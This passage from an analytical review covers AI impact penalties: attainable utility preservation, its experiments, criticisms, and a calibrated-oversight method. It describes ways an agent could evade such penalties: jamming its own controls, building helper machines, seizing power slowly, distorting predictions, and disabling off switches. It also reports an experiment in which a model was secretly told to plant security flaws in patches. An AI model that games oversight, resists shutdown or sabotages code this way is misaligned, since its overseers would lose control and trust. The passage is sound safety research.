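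If the conjecture is right, a penalty for gaining power removes the usual motive for causing a catastrophe, and the designer doesn't have to describe what people value. Turner's ideal agent would make paperclips by slightly improving the production process, without building many factories or copying itself. The designer also wouldn't have to decide whether a change to distant stars counts as large, or which storms the agent is responsible for, because the penalty depends on the agent's own abilities.

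The penalty would also restrain a well-meaning agent. Turner accepts that people could not ask such an agent to secure the future single-handedly against other dangerous AI systems, because that would take a great deal of power.

Turner supports the conjecture partly with mathematical results about how often the best policies in simplified environments keep more options open. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to a model that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. He denies that the theorems establish what the argument about AI catastrophe requires. If he is right, there is less reason to expect AI systems to seek power, but a penalty on power could still work when an agent does seek it.

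### How AUP turns power into a number

AUP came before the full argument about power, and Turner first gave a different reason for it. In his AXRP interview, he recalled looking for a way to keep an agent able to do many different things when it didn't yet know which human goal it was supposed to pursue. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) accordingly presents AUP as a way to leave designers room to correct a faulty reward, and the same calculation also serves to limit the agent's power.

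The designer first supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals that the agent is not asked to pursue. For each one, the agent estimates how much reward it could collect if it took a particular action now and then pursued that auxiliary goal as well as possible. This estimate is called a Q-value, and it gives less weight to rewards further in the future. The agent makes the same estimate for doing nothing now and pursuing the auxiliary goal from the next step. The absolute difference between the two estimates shows how far the action changes the agent's ability to achieve that goal. AUP averages these differences and multiplies the result by the penalty weight:

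AUP reward = task reward − λ × average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel in an office building. It could take a public corridor, or it could pick up a master key, which opens every door and would make this delivery quicker. The auxiliary goals are to stay near a window, stack chairs and face blue walls. The Q-values are invented.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Use the corridor | Take the master key | Change from taking the key |
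|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near a window | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Stack chairs | 6.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Face blue walls | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The average change from taking the key is (3 + 2 + 4)/3 = 3. Using the corridor changes the three values by 0.2, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.1. If the delivery earns 6 points with the key and 5 through the corridor, then at λ = 1 the robot scores 3 points if it takes the key and 4.9 if it uses the corridor. The robot uses the corridor when λ is above about 0.34. None of the auxiliary goals is about keys, but having the key makes all three easier to achieve.

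Random goals can also detect this kind of change. Turner and colleagues created them by giving every state a random score between 0 and 1. If an agent can choose any of n states and stay there, its best available score averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one state, 0.8 for four and 0.9 for nine. Gaining access to five more states therefore makes the agent better, on average, at these goals, even though the goals are meaningless. If power is the agent's average ability over all such goals, then the average absolute change in ability can't be smaller than the change in power. Any gain in power thus sets a minimum for the penalty, at least when there are enough random goals to represent the whole range.

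In the same calculation, no score can exceed 1, so an agent that starts with four states can raise its average score by at most 0.2, however many more states it acquires, while losing everything would lower the average by 0.8. An agent that already has many options would therefore receive only a small penalty for a huge increase in power. Auxiliary goals without a maximum score, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would reflect the increase better, but the choice of auxiliary goals would then matter more.

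AUP penalizes both increases and decreases in what the agent can achieve. Penalizing increases is meant to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, because an agent that expects to be shut down soon could achieve more by hiding from its designers than by doing nothing.

### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, in work first reported in 2019 and published at a conference in 2020. The first is the box puzzle from the relative reachability experiments, with a crate as the box. In the second, the shortest route to the goal runs into a person pacing back and forth. In the third, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps. In the fourth, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and the test is whether it then puts the vase back and lets it be destroyed. In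 the fifth, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

The agent earned 1 point for its task and lost 2 hidden points for the unwanted behaviour. The full AUP agent had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. It used 30 random auxiliary goals with a λ of 0.67, and divided the total change in their values by their total value after doing nothing. The other agents either lacked one part of this design or used another method.

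| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP counting only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
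| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

These failures follow from how the penalties are calculated. The starting-state baseline leads the agent to stop the pallet, just as it led agents to take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for as long as a vase that would have fallen off the belt stays whole, so it rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back. The stepwise baseline avoids this behavior, called offsetting, because the rescued vase stays whole if the agent then does nothing.

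The off-switch test is the closest to the worry about catastrophe, and the version without planning failed it. That version compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then pursuing an auxiliary goal. After waiting, though, the best way to pursue almost any auxiliary goal is to disable the switch on the next step, so the two options have nearly the same value. With a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1, although disabling it gains the agent a future worth 250 points. The full version corrects this by simulating the agent doing nothing for several more steps, long enough for the shutdown to happen.

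Even with random goals, five auxiliary functions were enough in the crate world, which needed the most. Completing the task could also count as a loss of power, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty for this was exactly λ, so with a task reward of 1, no agent with λ above 1 ever ended an episode by reaching its goal.

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted increases in reachability. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for those two design choices than for using random goals instead of reachability. It also provides little evidence about catastrophe, since only the off-switch test gave the agent a chance to gain lasting control over what people could do to it.

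### SafeLife

The gridworlds had at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and small disturbances can spread a long way. The agent is rewarded for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells, but its task reward does not protect existing green patterns. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the side-effect score.

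In SafeLife, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input. The autoencoder compressed each view of the grid into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The researchers did this because giving every state its own random score would have made the auxiliary goals far too hard to learn. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue the auxiliary reward. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while the researchers gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

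They compared this agent with four others. The first used the same standard learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), but had no penalty. The second also had no penalty and used a different method, deep Q-learning. The third was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting condition. The fourth was an AUP agent whose auxiliary reward came from a random formula applied to the view, without an autoencoder. The researchers tuned the settings only on the easiest building task and used them for every task. For each task, they generally created four sets of eight environments and trained every agent on each set with five random seeds.

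| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The hardest comparison for AUP was the simple penalty on changed cells. An agent trained with that penalty caused far fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells, and fewer among the extra green cells, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. The version of AUP with a random formula cut side effects by 48% in this last task and had little effect in the others.

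Turner and colleagues did not expect one auxiliary goal to be enough, or more goals to make the agent perform worse. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the average reward was 30.9 with one goal, 29.6 with two, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. Raising the final penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.5 also cut the reward, to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving.

AUP's benefit was also smaller in these runs. With the standard settings, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half as many side effects, compared with 28% as many in the main experiment. The benefit was smaller still when every episode took place in a new environment, where the best AUP agent caused about 22% fewer side effects than PPO for nearly the same reward. The main results came from the environments in which the agents had trained, so the 22% figure is the better guide to how AUP would perform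 in unfamiliar ones.

The SafeLife experiments showed that a value-agnostic penalty could reduce side effects in a large, unpredictable environment without making the agent useless. But they are indirect evidence for Turner's argument about catastrophe. A SafeLife agent can't take resources from people or stop them from switching it off, and the score measures damage to green patterns, which fits Krakovna's purpose for a penalty better than Turner's. The agents could also do damage during training, because AUP shapes only the policy they eventually learn.

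### Is AUP a different kind of measure?

Turner has insisted that AUP differs in kind from relative reachability, and that people misunderstand it when they think it measures changes in the state of the world. Relative reachability needs a description of states, a measure of how far apart they are, and some judgement about which ones matter, whereas AUP needs only a model of what the agent can do and observe.

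Turner's main example compares rotating an enormous shell of the observable universe by 180 degrees, in a region nobody can ever reach, with ruining the Earth except for what one person needs to survive. Relative reachability assigns the maximum impact to the rotation, because every previously reachable state had the shell in its original position. But the rotation takes away nothing the person could have used, while ruining the Earth takes away most of what they care about. Turner concludes that attainable utility gives the right answer and relative reachability the wrong one.

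He makes the same point about a wall that someone paints yellow with permanent paint. States with the wall's old color can no longer be reached. But an agent whose auxiliary goal is to see blue can still do so by looking at another part of the room, so AUP counts the change as small.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Turner's explanations differed from those behind relative reachability, but doubted that the methods differed so much. Relative reachability could also count increases in reachability, and would then penalize an agent for gaining resources that let it reach more states. After talking with Turner, Shah distinguished a theory of impact from the AUP method. According to the theory, an event matters to people when it changes their ability to get what they want. Because people's goals are unknown, AUP has to measure changes in the agent's ability to achieve substitute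 goals instead. Many of Turner's arguments support the theory, and relative reachability has no comparable theory behind it.

Shah also conceded that, in practice, AUP penalizes an ordinary irreversible change, such as the painted wall, much less than relative reachability does, so gains in power stand out more under AUP. But a designer could get a similar result from relative reachability by describing states only in terms of a few chosen features. Krakovna similarly concluded that AUP can also depend on the description, because a random auxiliary goal may score blue and green vases differently if the description distinguishes them. She thought either measure avoids the problem if the designer describes the world only as finely as the true reward requires, and relative reachability counts how easily the agent can reach whole groups of states.

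The formulas support Shah on the general question, because Turner and colleagues themselves derive relative reachability as a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state. But Turner is right about the shell. Suppose nine states are reachable before the rotation and nine different ones afterwards, so that all nine of the original goals become impossible. If a goal instead gives every state a random score between 0 and 1, the best available score is about 0.9 both before and after the rotation, and it changes by only about 0.09 on average. With 99 states on each side, the change falls to about 0.01. The two measures can therefore give very different results for the same event because they use different auxiliary goals.

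Turner also cited SafeLife as support. He argued that if AUP worked by tracking access to states, a larger environment should need more auxiliary goals, yet SafeLife needed only one, while the smaller crate world had needed five. This evidence is weaker because no one has explained why four goals did so much worse than one in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty might be helping the agent learn its task in some other way, but they left the question open.

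### Lowering the penalty without giving up power

AUP compares each action with what the agent could have done instead, so an agent can lower its penalty by changing the alternative. Suppose a job tomorrow is worth 10 points but carries a penalty of 6 compared with doing nothing. Today the agent can jam its own controls, at a penalty of 1, so that tomorrow it will do the job whatever it chooses. Choosing to do nothing would then have the same result as choosing to do the job, so tomorrow's penalty is zero. The agent ends up with 9 points instead of 4.

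Researchers call this dynamic inconsistency. In a fixed environment, an agent that plans consistently should never gain merely by restricting its own later choices. Here the agent gains 5 points from the restriction, although the job and its consequences are the same.

Shah replied that AUP's reward depends only on the present state and action, and agents that maximize such a reward normally plan consistently. The inconsistency appears because the example treats the jammed controls as outside the formal environment, even though they affect the penalty. If the state includes whether the controls are jammed, the agent plans consistently again. But as Shah acknowledged, its reward then depends on whether it has restricted itself, which designers don't want. His reply corrects the explanation of the inconsistency, but the agent still has the same reason to jam its controls.

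An agent might also build a second machine without changing its own abilities. If that machine pursues the agent's task but would never help with the auxiliary goals, its power hardly affects the measure.

Gaining power slowly is another difficulty, and it requires no tampering. Suppose an agent could seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps, and that doing so is the best way to begin on every auxiliary goal. Its Q-values already include the benefits of control, because they assume that it pursues each goal as well as possible. Each step of the plan brings those benefits only one step closer than waiting would, which raises the Q-values by about 0.4% when γ = 0.996. Under the scaling used in the gridworlds, the total penalty for all 100 steps is about 0.4λ, however much control the agent gains. The nine-step planning that solved the off-switch test would not help much, because a single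 step followed by eight steps of waiting still brings control only slightly closer.

### What became of the programme

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines AUP with his later work on why agents might seek power. By then he had moved away from random goals for very capable agents. In the essays, he proposes using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, so that the agent would do the task but be penalized for becoming more able to do it. He thought a version of this might work, but he wrote in the same essays that he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI.

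He was more hopeful about systems less capable than people. In 2021 he still expected AUP to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem when one such agent serves one person, particularly if the agent is a robot handling nearby objects. He expected more trouble with agents that have no body or that affect things far away, since those effects may never change what the agent itself can do. Krakovna later agreed that impact measures were not very useful for aligning AI, except for clarifying the concepts, and she had also stopped working on them.

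Turner has also come to doubt that a reward function specifies the agent's goal, an assumption behind the whole approach. He added a warning to the essays that they make this assumption. He now thinks of reward mainly as a signal that changes the agent during training. If so, subtracting a penalty for power from the reward doesn't guarantee an agent that wants to avoid power. What the agent learns depends on which actions it tried in training and how each one changed it. An agent that never had a chance to seize control in training would never have received the penalty for doing so.

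In October 2024 he looked back on the work with affection but found its suggested uses quaint. Between 2018 and 2021 he had expected advanced AI to take longer and to come from reinforcement learning in simulated games and from robots, but systems that learned from language arrived first.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops AUP's formula further. It replaces the Q-values with other ways of scoring an action, and adjusts the weight λ while the system is running. The adjustment uses conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, to obtain guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is a more principled way to set λ than lowering it until the agent starts to move. But a limit on a long-run rate suits mistakes that people can observe and survive many times, whereas an agent that seizes control permanently has to do so only once.

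## The view that penalties are a safeguard for uncertain objectives and limited tasks

A designer who doubts that an impact penalty could restrain an extremely powerful AI might still want one for a more modest purpose. In 2019 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI safety, suggested that some critics fault impact measures for failing at tasks they were never meant for. He distinguished four uses, which differ in what the penalty must achieve and how long it must stay in place.

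| Use | What the penalty must achieve | When designers could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Regularizer on an objective that may be wrong | Stop the agent from acting drastically on weak evidence about what people want | Gradually, as the evidence improves |
| Precaution during testing | Prevent a disaster while nobody knows what the system will do | After the tests |
| Limit on a system built for one task | Let the system finish the task and do little else | Never, while that system is running |
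| Way to clarify concepts | Nothing, since no system has to run it | Does not apply |

### Caution when evidence is short

Regularization in machine learning deals with a shortage of evidence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to predict how many minutes rain adds to a delivery, and its model has a single parameter, w, for the delay. Ridge regression, a standard method, chooses the w that minimizes

sum of squared errors + λ × w²

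Every rainy delivery so far has been exactly 10 minutes late. Without the second term, one delivery would set w to 10. With it, n deliveries give w = 10n/(n + λ). At λ = 4, the estimate is 2 minutes after one delivery, 5 after four and 9.6 after 96. The penalty on large parameters keeps the estimate close to zero at first and matters less as data come in. It has the same effect as believing, before seeing any data, that w is probably close to zero.

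Barnett applies this to an AI system that is still learning what people want. An impact penalty would discourage the system from changing the world based on a mistaken first guess. In his example, the system starts with laundry and dishes, and takes on larger tasks, such as running a company, only once it understands people well. He didn't expect things to happen this way, and he wasn't optimistic about teaching an AI all of human values. But he thought a penalty could also help systems that learn a narrower set.

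Unlike the penalty in ridge regression, an impact penalty does not automatically fade as more data arrive. In ridge regression, each new data point adds a squared error while the formula still contains only one λ term, so the data eventually outweigh the penalty. A robot that crosses a room a thousand times collects a thousand task rewards and a thousand penalties, and learns nothing about whether people mind a broken vase. Someone has to decide what counts as evidence about the objective, and lower λ as that evidence accumulates.

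The firm can also choose λ by setting aside some of its delivery records and checking which value gives the best predictions for them. If it chooses badly, a few parcels arrive late, whereas a designer can't test values of λ by seeing which ones lead to catastrophe. And it is harmless to guess that a delay will be zero, but doing nothing can cause harm, as it would in a car on a winding road.

### An objective that the agent learns later

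Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) formalize this temporary caution in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. A person knows the true reward function, while the agent knows only how probable each candidate is. The person announces the true function at a random time, and the agent can't learn any more about it before then. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits near many likely customers.

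After the announcement, the agent should simply pursue the true reward. While it waits, the best policy balances the reward it expects to collect, averaged over the candidates, against its ability to pursue whichever candidate turns out to be true. If the chance of an announcement is the same number p at every step, the agent can act as if each state had the reward

(1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable value

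The attainable value is the total discounted reward the agent could collect from that state if it knew the objective. The agent also replaces its discount factor γ with (1 − p)γ. With these changes, an ordinary planning method can solve a type of problem that is generally very hard to solve computationally.

Suppose a robot is clearing a workshop, and its discount factor is γ = 0.9. If it throws the old parts away, it earns 1 point per step on average, and nothing it learns later can improve on that, so the attainable value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it stacks the parts against a wall, it earns 0.8 points per step, but it could do better once it knows what the owner wants, and the attainable value is 14.

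| Chance of an announcement per step | Throw the parts away | Stack them |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.90 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14 = 2.12 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 14 = 0.93 |

The robot keeps the parts if it expects to hear from the owner within about 21 steps, and otherwise throws them away. The penalty weight therefore reflects how soon the robot expects to hear from the owner. When Turner and colleagues rearrange the formula to look like an impact penalty, the weight is p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 for p = 0.1 and 1 for p = 0.5. An agent that nobody will ever correct can't do better than maximize the average of the candidate rewards. In this model, caution helps only because someone will later use the options it preserves.

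The rearranged formula penalizes the agent for losing the ability to achieve the candidate objectives and rewards it for gaining ability, whereas AUP penalizes both. Turner and colleagues warn that maximizing an agent's power may be unwise, since a powerful agent may prevent people from correcting it. Their model omits this danger because the announcement comes at the same time whatever the agent does. The derivation therefore supports preserving options, as Krakovna wants, but not the limit on power that Turner had earlier wanted from AUP. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not derived AUP, or any other existing measure, as a solution to their problem.

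Turner and colleagues ran their experiments in the gridworlds with the crate and the pacing person. An AUP agent and an agent without a penalty each acted for 10 steps, and the researchers then calculated how well each could do if it learned the true objective at that point. Over 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent scored higher on 78% in the crate world but on only 49% in the world with the person, and they were unsure why the results differed. AUP led by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds when the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, and trailed by only 2 and 20 points when it was the exact opposite.

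The researchers also tried a penalty that penalized the agent for gains in average ability and rewarded it for losses, the reverse of what their formula implies. This agent behaved exactly as the AUP agent did while it waited. The two gridworlds therefore can't show which kind of change a penalty should count.

### Precaution during testing

Barnett argues for a penalty during testing because of the risk of mesa-optimization, in which training for one objective produces a model that pursues a different one. Such a model might do something drastic before anyone discovered the difference. The penalty would limit the damage, and the designers would leave it out of the deployed system.

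Subtracting a penalty from the training reward doesn't solve this directly, since the model's own objective may ignore the reward. Barnett suggests searching only among models whose objectives designers can read, and adding the penalty to those objectives, but he found it hard to imagine exactly how. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, discusses training the model to convince an overseer that its internal algorithm meets some standard of minimal impact. Hubinger notes that this is very different from how impact measures are usually used, and he is skeptical of it too.

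Removing the penalty after testing creates another difficulty, because designers have tested the system only with it. They could lower the penalty's weight in stages and test at each stage, but they would again risk skipping the safe range.

### One task and nothing else

The limited systems Barnett had in mind were oracles, which only answer questions, and systems that carry out one important task, perhaps to give people more time to solve the remaining safety problems. The penalty would let an oracle give useful information but discourage it from reshaping the world in the process.

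Naiff and Goel explain the aim of low-impact research with a problem posed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. An AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, and do nothing else. Nobody can copy a strawberry that exactly today, so success would show that the AI is powerful. Doing the particular task people chose would show that they can direct it, and stopping there would show that it is safe. Low-impact research deals with the instruction to do nothing else.

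The strawberry problem tests whether an AI respects a limit by asking it to copy a strawberry and do nothing else. The limit is unclear because the AI has to get the material from somewhere and would probably have to invent new technology, so "nothing else" must allow whatever the job requires. Some researchers also object that an AI with good values might fail the test. Nearly two people die every second, and an AI that cared about them might not be willing to copy a strawberry and then stop. A designer wants a system with one job to respect such a limit, but perhaps doesn't want the same from a system that is supposed to look after people.

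Armstrong and Levinstein's measures count only effects the agent can predict. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the agent a reason to distort its own predictions. If it came to believe its plan was harmless, its penalty would be low whatever the plan did. They think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because the false belief would help the agent achieve its goals in the real world. They found little research on the problem.

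Like Armstrong and Levinstein, they doubt that designers can safely lower the weight step by step. Their additional reason is that the designers might not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

Naiff and Goel instead suggest treating impact as investors treat risk. The agent would reject an action if another offered as much value for less impact. It would also avoid high-impact actions with small or doubtful benefits, such as restraining someone it predicts might commit a crime. These rules exclude some bad choices, but designers still have to decide how much impact a given benefit is worth.

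### Adjusting the weight during use

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati ask the designer for an acceptable rate of violations instead of a value for λ. Their system has a main agent that gives each available action a utility score. One of the actions is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. AUP would measure impact with the Q-values of auxiliary goals, which are hard to calculate for a language model. Overman and Bayati accept any function that gives an action a number, such as a smaller model's rating of how suspicious some code looks. They call these functions overseers, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

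utility − λ × sum over overseers i of |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(baseline)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. After the action, the system receives a report of the loss, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and at most 1. It then adjusts the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The target rate is α, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, which corresponds to a violation rate of 1 in 20.

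Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the situations that the system faces. It does require a finite number of situations and actions, a baseline that never causes a loss, and some penalty for every other action. If λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the extra term is 11/n, so a 5% target allows a rate of up to 16% over the first 100 steps and about 6% over the first 1,000. Delayed reports add a term that also shrinks over time, but a consistent error in the reports need not shrink at all.

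In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. For about half of the problems, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. They never sabotaged the other two patches, and they used the quickest one as the baseline. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch in ten calls, each of which also included four random files from the project.

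| Rule for choosing a patch | Sabotaged patches chosen | Problems solved | Problems solved by a random rule with the same sabotage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The sabotage rates stayed close to the targets, even when the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through and later lowered it again. With a 5% target, the rate in each phase was between 3.8% and 6.7%.

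The random rule in the table was calculated from the published figures. It ignores the overseers and picks the thorough patch just often enough to match the calibrated system's sabotage rate, and the baseline patch the rest of the time. With a 5% target, the calibrated system solved only about two more of the 300 problems than this rule would. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the overseers could tell sabotaged patches from honest ones, though it is good evidence that the method can hold the sabotage rate at a chosen level.

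The overseers seem to have been more useful in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In one game, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward (55.5, compared with 54.0 for the unconstrained agent). In another, a 10% target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2%, but also reduced the reward by about a quarter.

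Overman and Bayati compared their adaptive method with AUP in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The AUP agent, with λ fixed at 0.2, harmed animals on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62. The adaptive agent harmed animals on 22.9% of steps and earned a reward of 70. In one winter test, the AUP agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row, while the adaptive agent explored nearly twice as many squares but did more harm (55, compared with 19).

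In this method, the weight λ falls as evidence comes in, much as Barnett imagined for a regularizer. But the evidence is only about the system's recent behavior, and the system's objective could still be wrong. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a hundred safe actions in a row lower λ by 1.5, even if the system is only waiting for a better chance to do harm.

### Which criticisms apply to which uses

Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's work but wrote that he thought research on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the central problems of AI alignment. Turner responded by asking for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* and listing several himself, including that a solution probably wouldn't help anyone give an AI the right values. This objection is serious if the penalty is supposed to replace the work of giving an AI those values, but it has little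 force if the penalty is a regularizer that supports a system while it learns values, or a limit on a system that has only one job.

Competition is a stronger objection to limited systems. A penalty takes time to build, compute and tune, and Barnett himself doubted that a general low-impact system could compete with rivals that had no penalty. Turner adds that if people can build powerful AI but can't align it, the first developer to set the penalty too low or remove it could cause the disaster that everyone else had avoided, and even a perfect impact measure would not prevent this. The objection is weaker when the penalty applies only during testing, because customers never use the restricted version.

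Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher whom Turner quotes, expects things to go wrong gradually, as AI speeds up change and people lose track of what is happening. People would then want AI systems to help them negotiate, enforce agreements and improve institutions. Christiano asks in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more objective impact than the intended ones. His question is an objection to using an impact penalty, temporary or permanent, on any general-purpose assistant.

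Christiano accepts that low impact would matter if people could build an AI that would rapidly transform the world, had decided not to, and were afraid of doing so by accident. He thinks this situation is unlikely, but a laboratory testing a very capable system could be in a similar position, so his argument leaves room for a penalty during testing.

### Research for the sake of clearer concepts

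Barnett's remaining use for research on impact doesn't require a working penalty. He compares the research to David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The classification helps people see which of these problems they have, although it doesn't solve any of them. Similarly, work on impact separated changes in the state of the world from changes in what people can achieve. Turner wrote that this use excited him most.

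Hubinger's post on value-neutrality shows how such a concept can be useful elsewhere. He wanted to check whether a method of optimization helps with every objective about equally. AUP averages the changes in what an agent can achieve, whereas this check would measure how much they vary. Changes of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as changes of 0, 0 and 9, but only the second set favors one objective over the others.

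Barnett anticipated the objection that almost any research clarifies something. He argued for studying impact in particular because it directs attention to avoiding catastrophes and because it had made visible progress. The first reason applies at least as well to corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Hubinger thinks that understanding how corrigibility works inside a system is more promising. As for progress, Naiff and Goel raised the possibility in 2023 that arguing over definitions, each of which turned out to have flaws, had held the field back.

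The 2022 formalization supports Barnett's defense better than either of his own reasons does. It links the penalty weight to the chance of correction, and it shows that preserving options and limiting power can require treating gains in ability in opposite ways. But a precise description of how an agent should behave isn't a method for training one to behave that way, and Turner and colleagues think most of the work on low-impact superintelligent AI begins with that problem.

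## Whether temporary effects should count

In the 2022 model, options matter because someone will use them later. It is unclear how a penalty should treat a change that ends before anyone needs the option. Suppose a robot cleans a clinic at night. It moves a chair and puts it back before anyone comes in. It switches off the heating in a ward and turns it on again by morning, after the patients have spent a cold night. It unplugs a refrigerator to use the socket and plugs it back in an hour later, but the vaccines inside have spoiled.

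The robot reverses all three changes. Moving the chair harms nobody, switching off the heating hurts people while it is off, and unplugging the refrigerator causes harm that remains after the robot plugs it back in. Krakovna, Turner and Barnett have not all said how a penalty should treat each case, but the purposes they give for a penalty imply different answers.

| Purpose of the penalty | Chair | Cold ward | Spoiled vaccines |
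|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent side effects of every size | Ignore | Count | Count |
| Prevent catastrophes | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore, unless a great deal depends on them |
| Restrain an agent whose objective is uncertain | Count slightly | Count, if the objective might include the patients' comfort | Count |

The purpose Krakovna gives for impact penalties applies to the cold ward, but her explanation of why side effects matter does not. If side effects matter only because they interfere with later tasks, the cold night is irrelevant, since the heating is back on when the next task begins. A designer who wants to protect the patients must also assume that people mind being cold.

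Turner considers an event catastrophic if it destroys someone's ability to get what they want, which one cold night doesn't do. But a penalty on gaining power can't ignore temporary control. An agent that locks its operators out for an hour may later let them back in, but nobody can make it do so during that hour. The penalty has to apply when the agent takes control, before anyone knows how long that control will last.

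Whether temporary effects should count depends on which of the safeguards in Barnett's *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* the penalty is meant to provide. A penalty that only has to prevent disasters during testing can ignore the cold ward, but a limit on a system built to clean floors should count it, because it wasn't necessary for cleaning the floor.

When the objective is uncertain, the 2022 model gives a way to calculate how much the chair matters. The chair matters only if someone announces the true objective while it is out of place. If the chance of an announcement is 0.1 per step and the chair is away for three steps, the chance of an announcement during that time is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. At 0.01 per step, it is 3%. The cold ward affects a separate part of the model, the average reward the agent collects while it waits.

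### What the measures register

Relative reachability counts a temporary change only by the delay it causes. Suppose a crate blocks a doorway for three steps, and a certain state is two steps away through the doorway. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reachability of that state is 0.9² = 0.81 when the doorway is clear. With the crate in place, the agent must first wait three steps, so reachability falls to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Without discounting (γ = 1), reachability is 1 in both cases, because the agent can still reach the state eventually.

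Blocking the doorway permanently would reduce reachability to 0 under either setting, so the temporary blockage counts 27% as much as a permanent one with γ = 0.9 and 3% as much with γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, it does not count at all. A designer can choose any of these weights by changing γ.

The discount factor γ can't distinguish the chair from the cold ward. The formula gives the same number whether the room behind the door is empty or holds someone in pain waiting for help. If the robot needs ten steps to put the chair back and ten to warm the ward, both changes delay the return to the original state equally. The value weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggested would distinguish the two cases, but only with information about human preferences.

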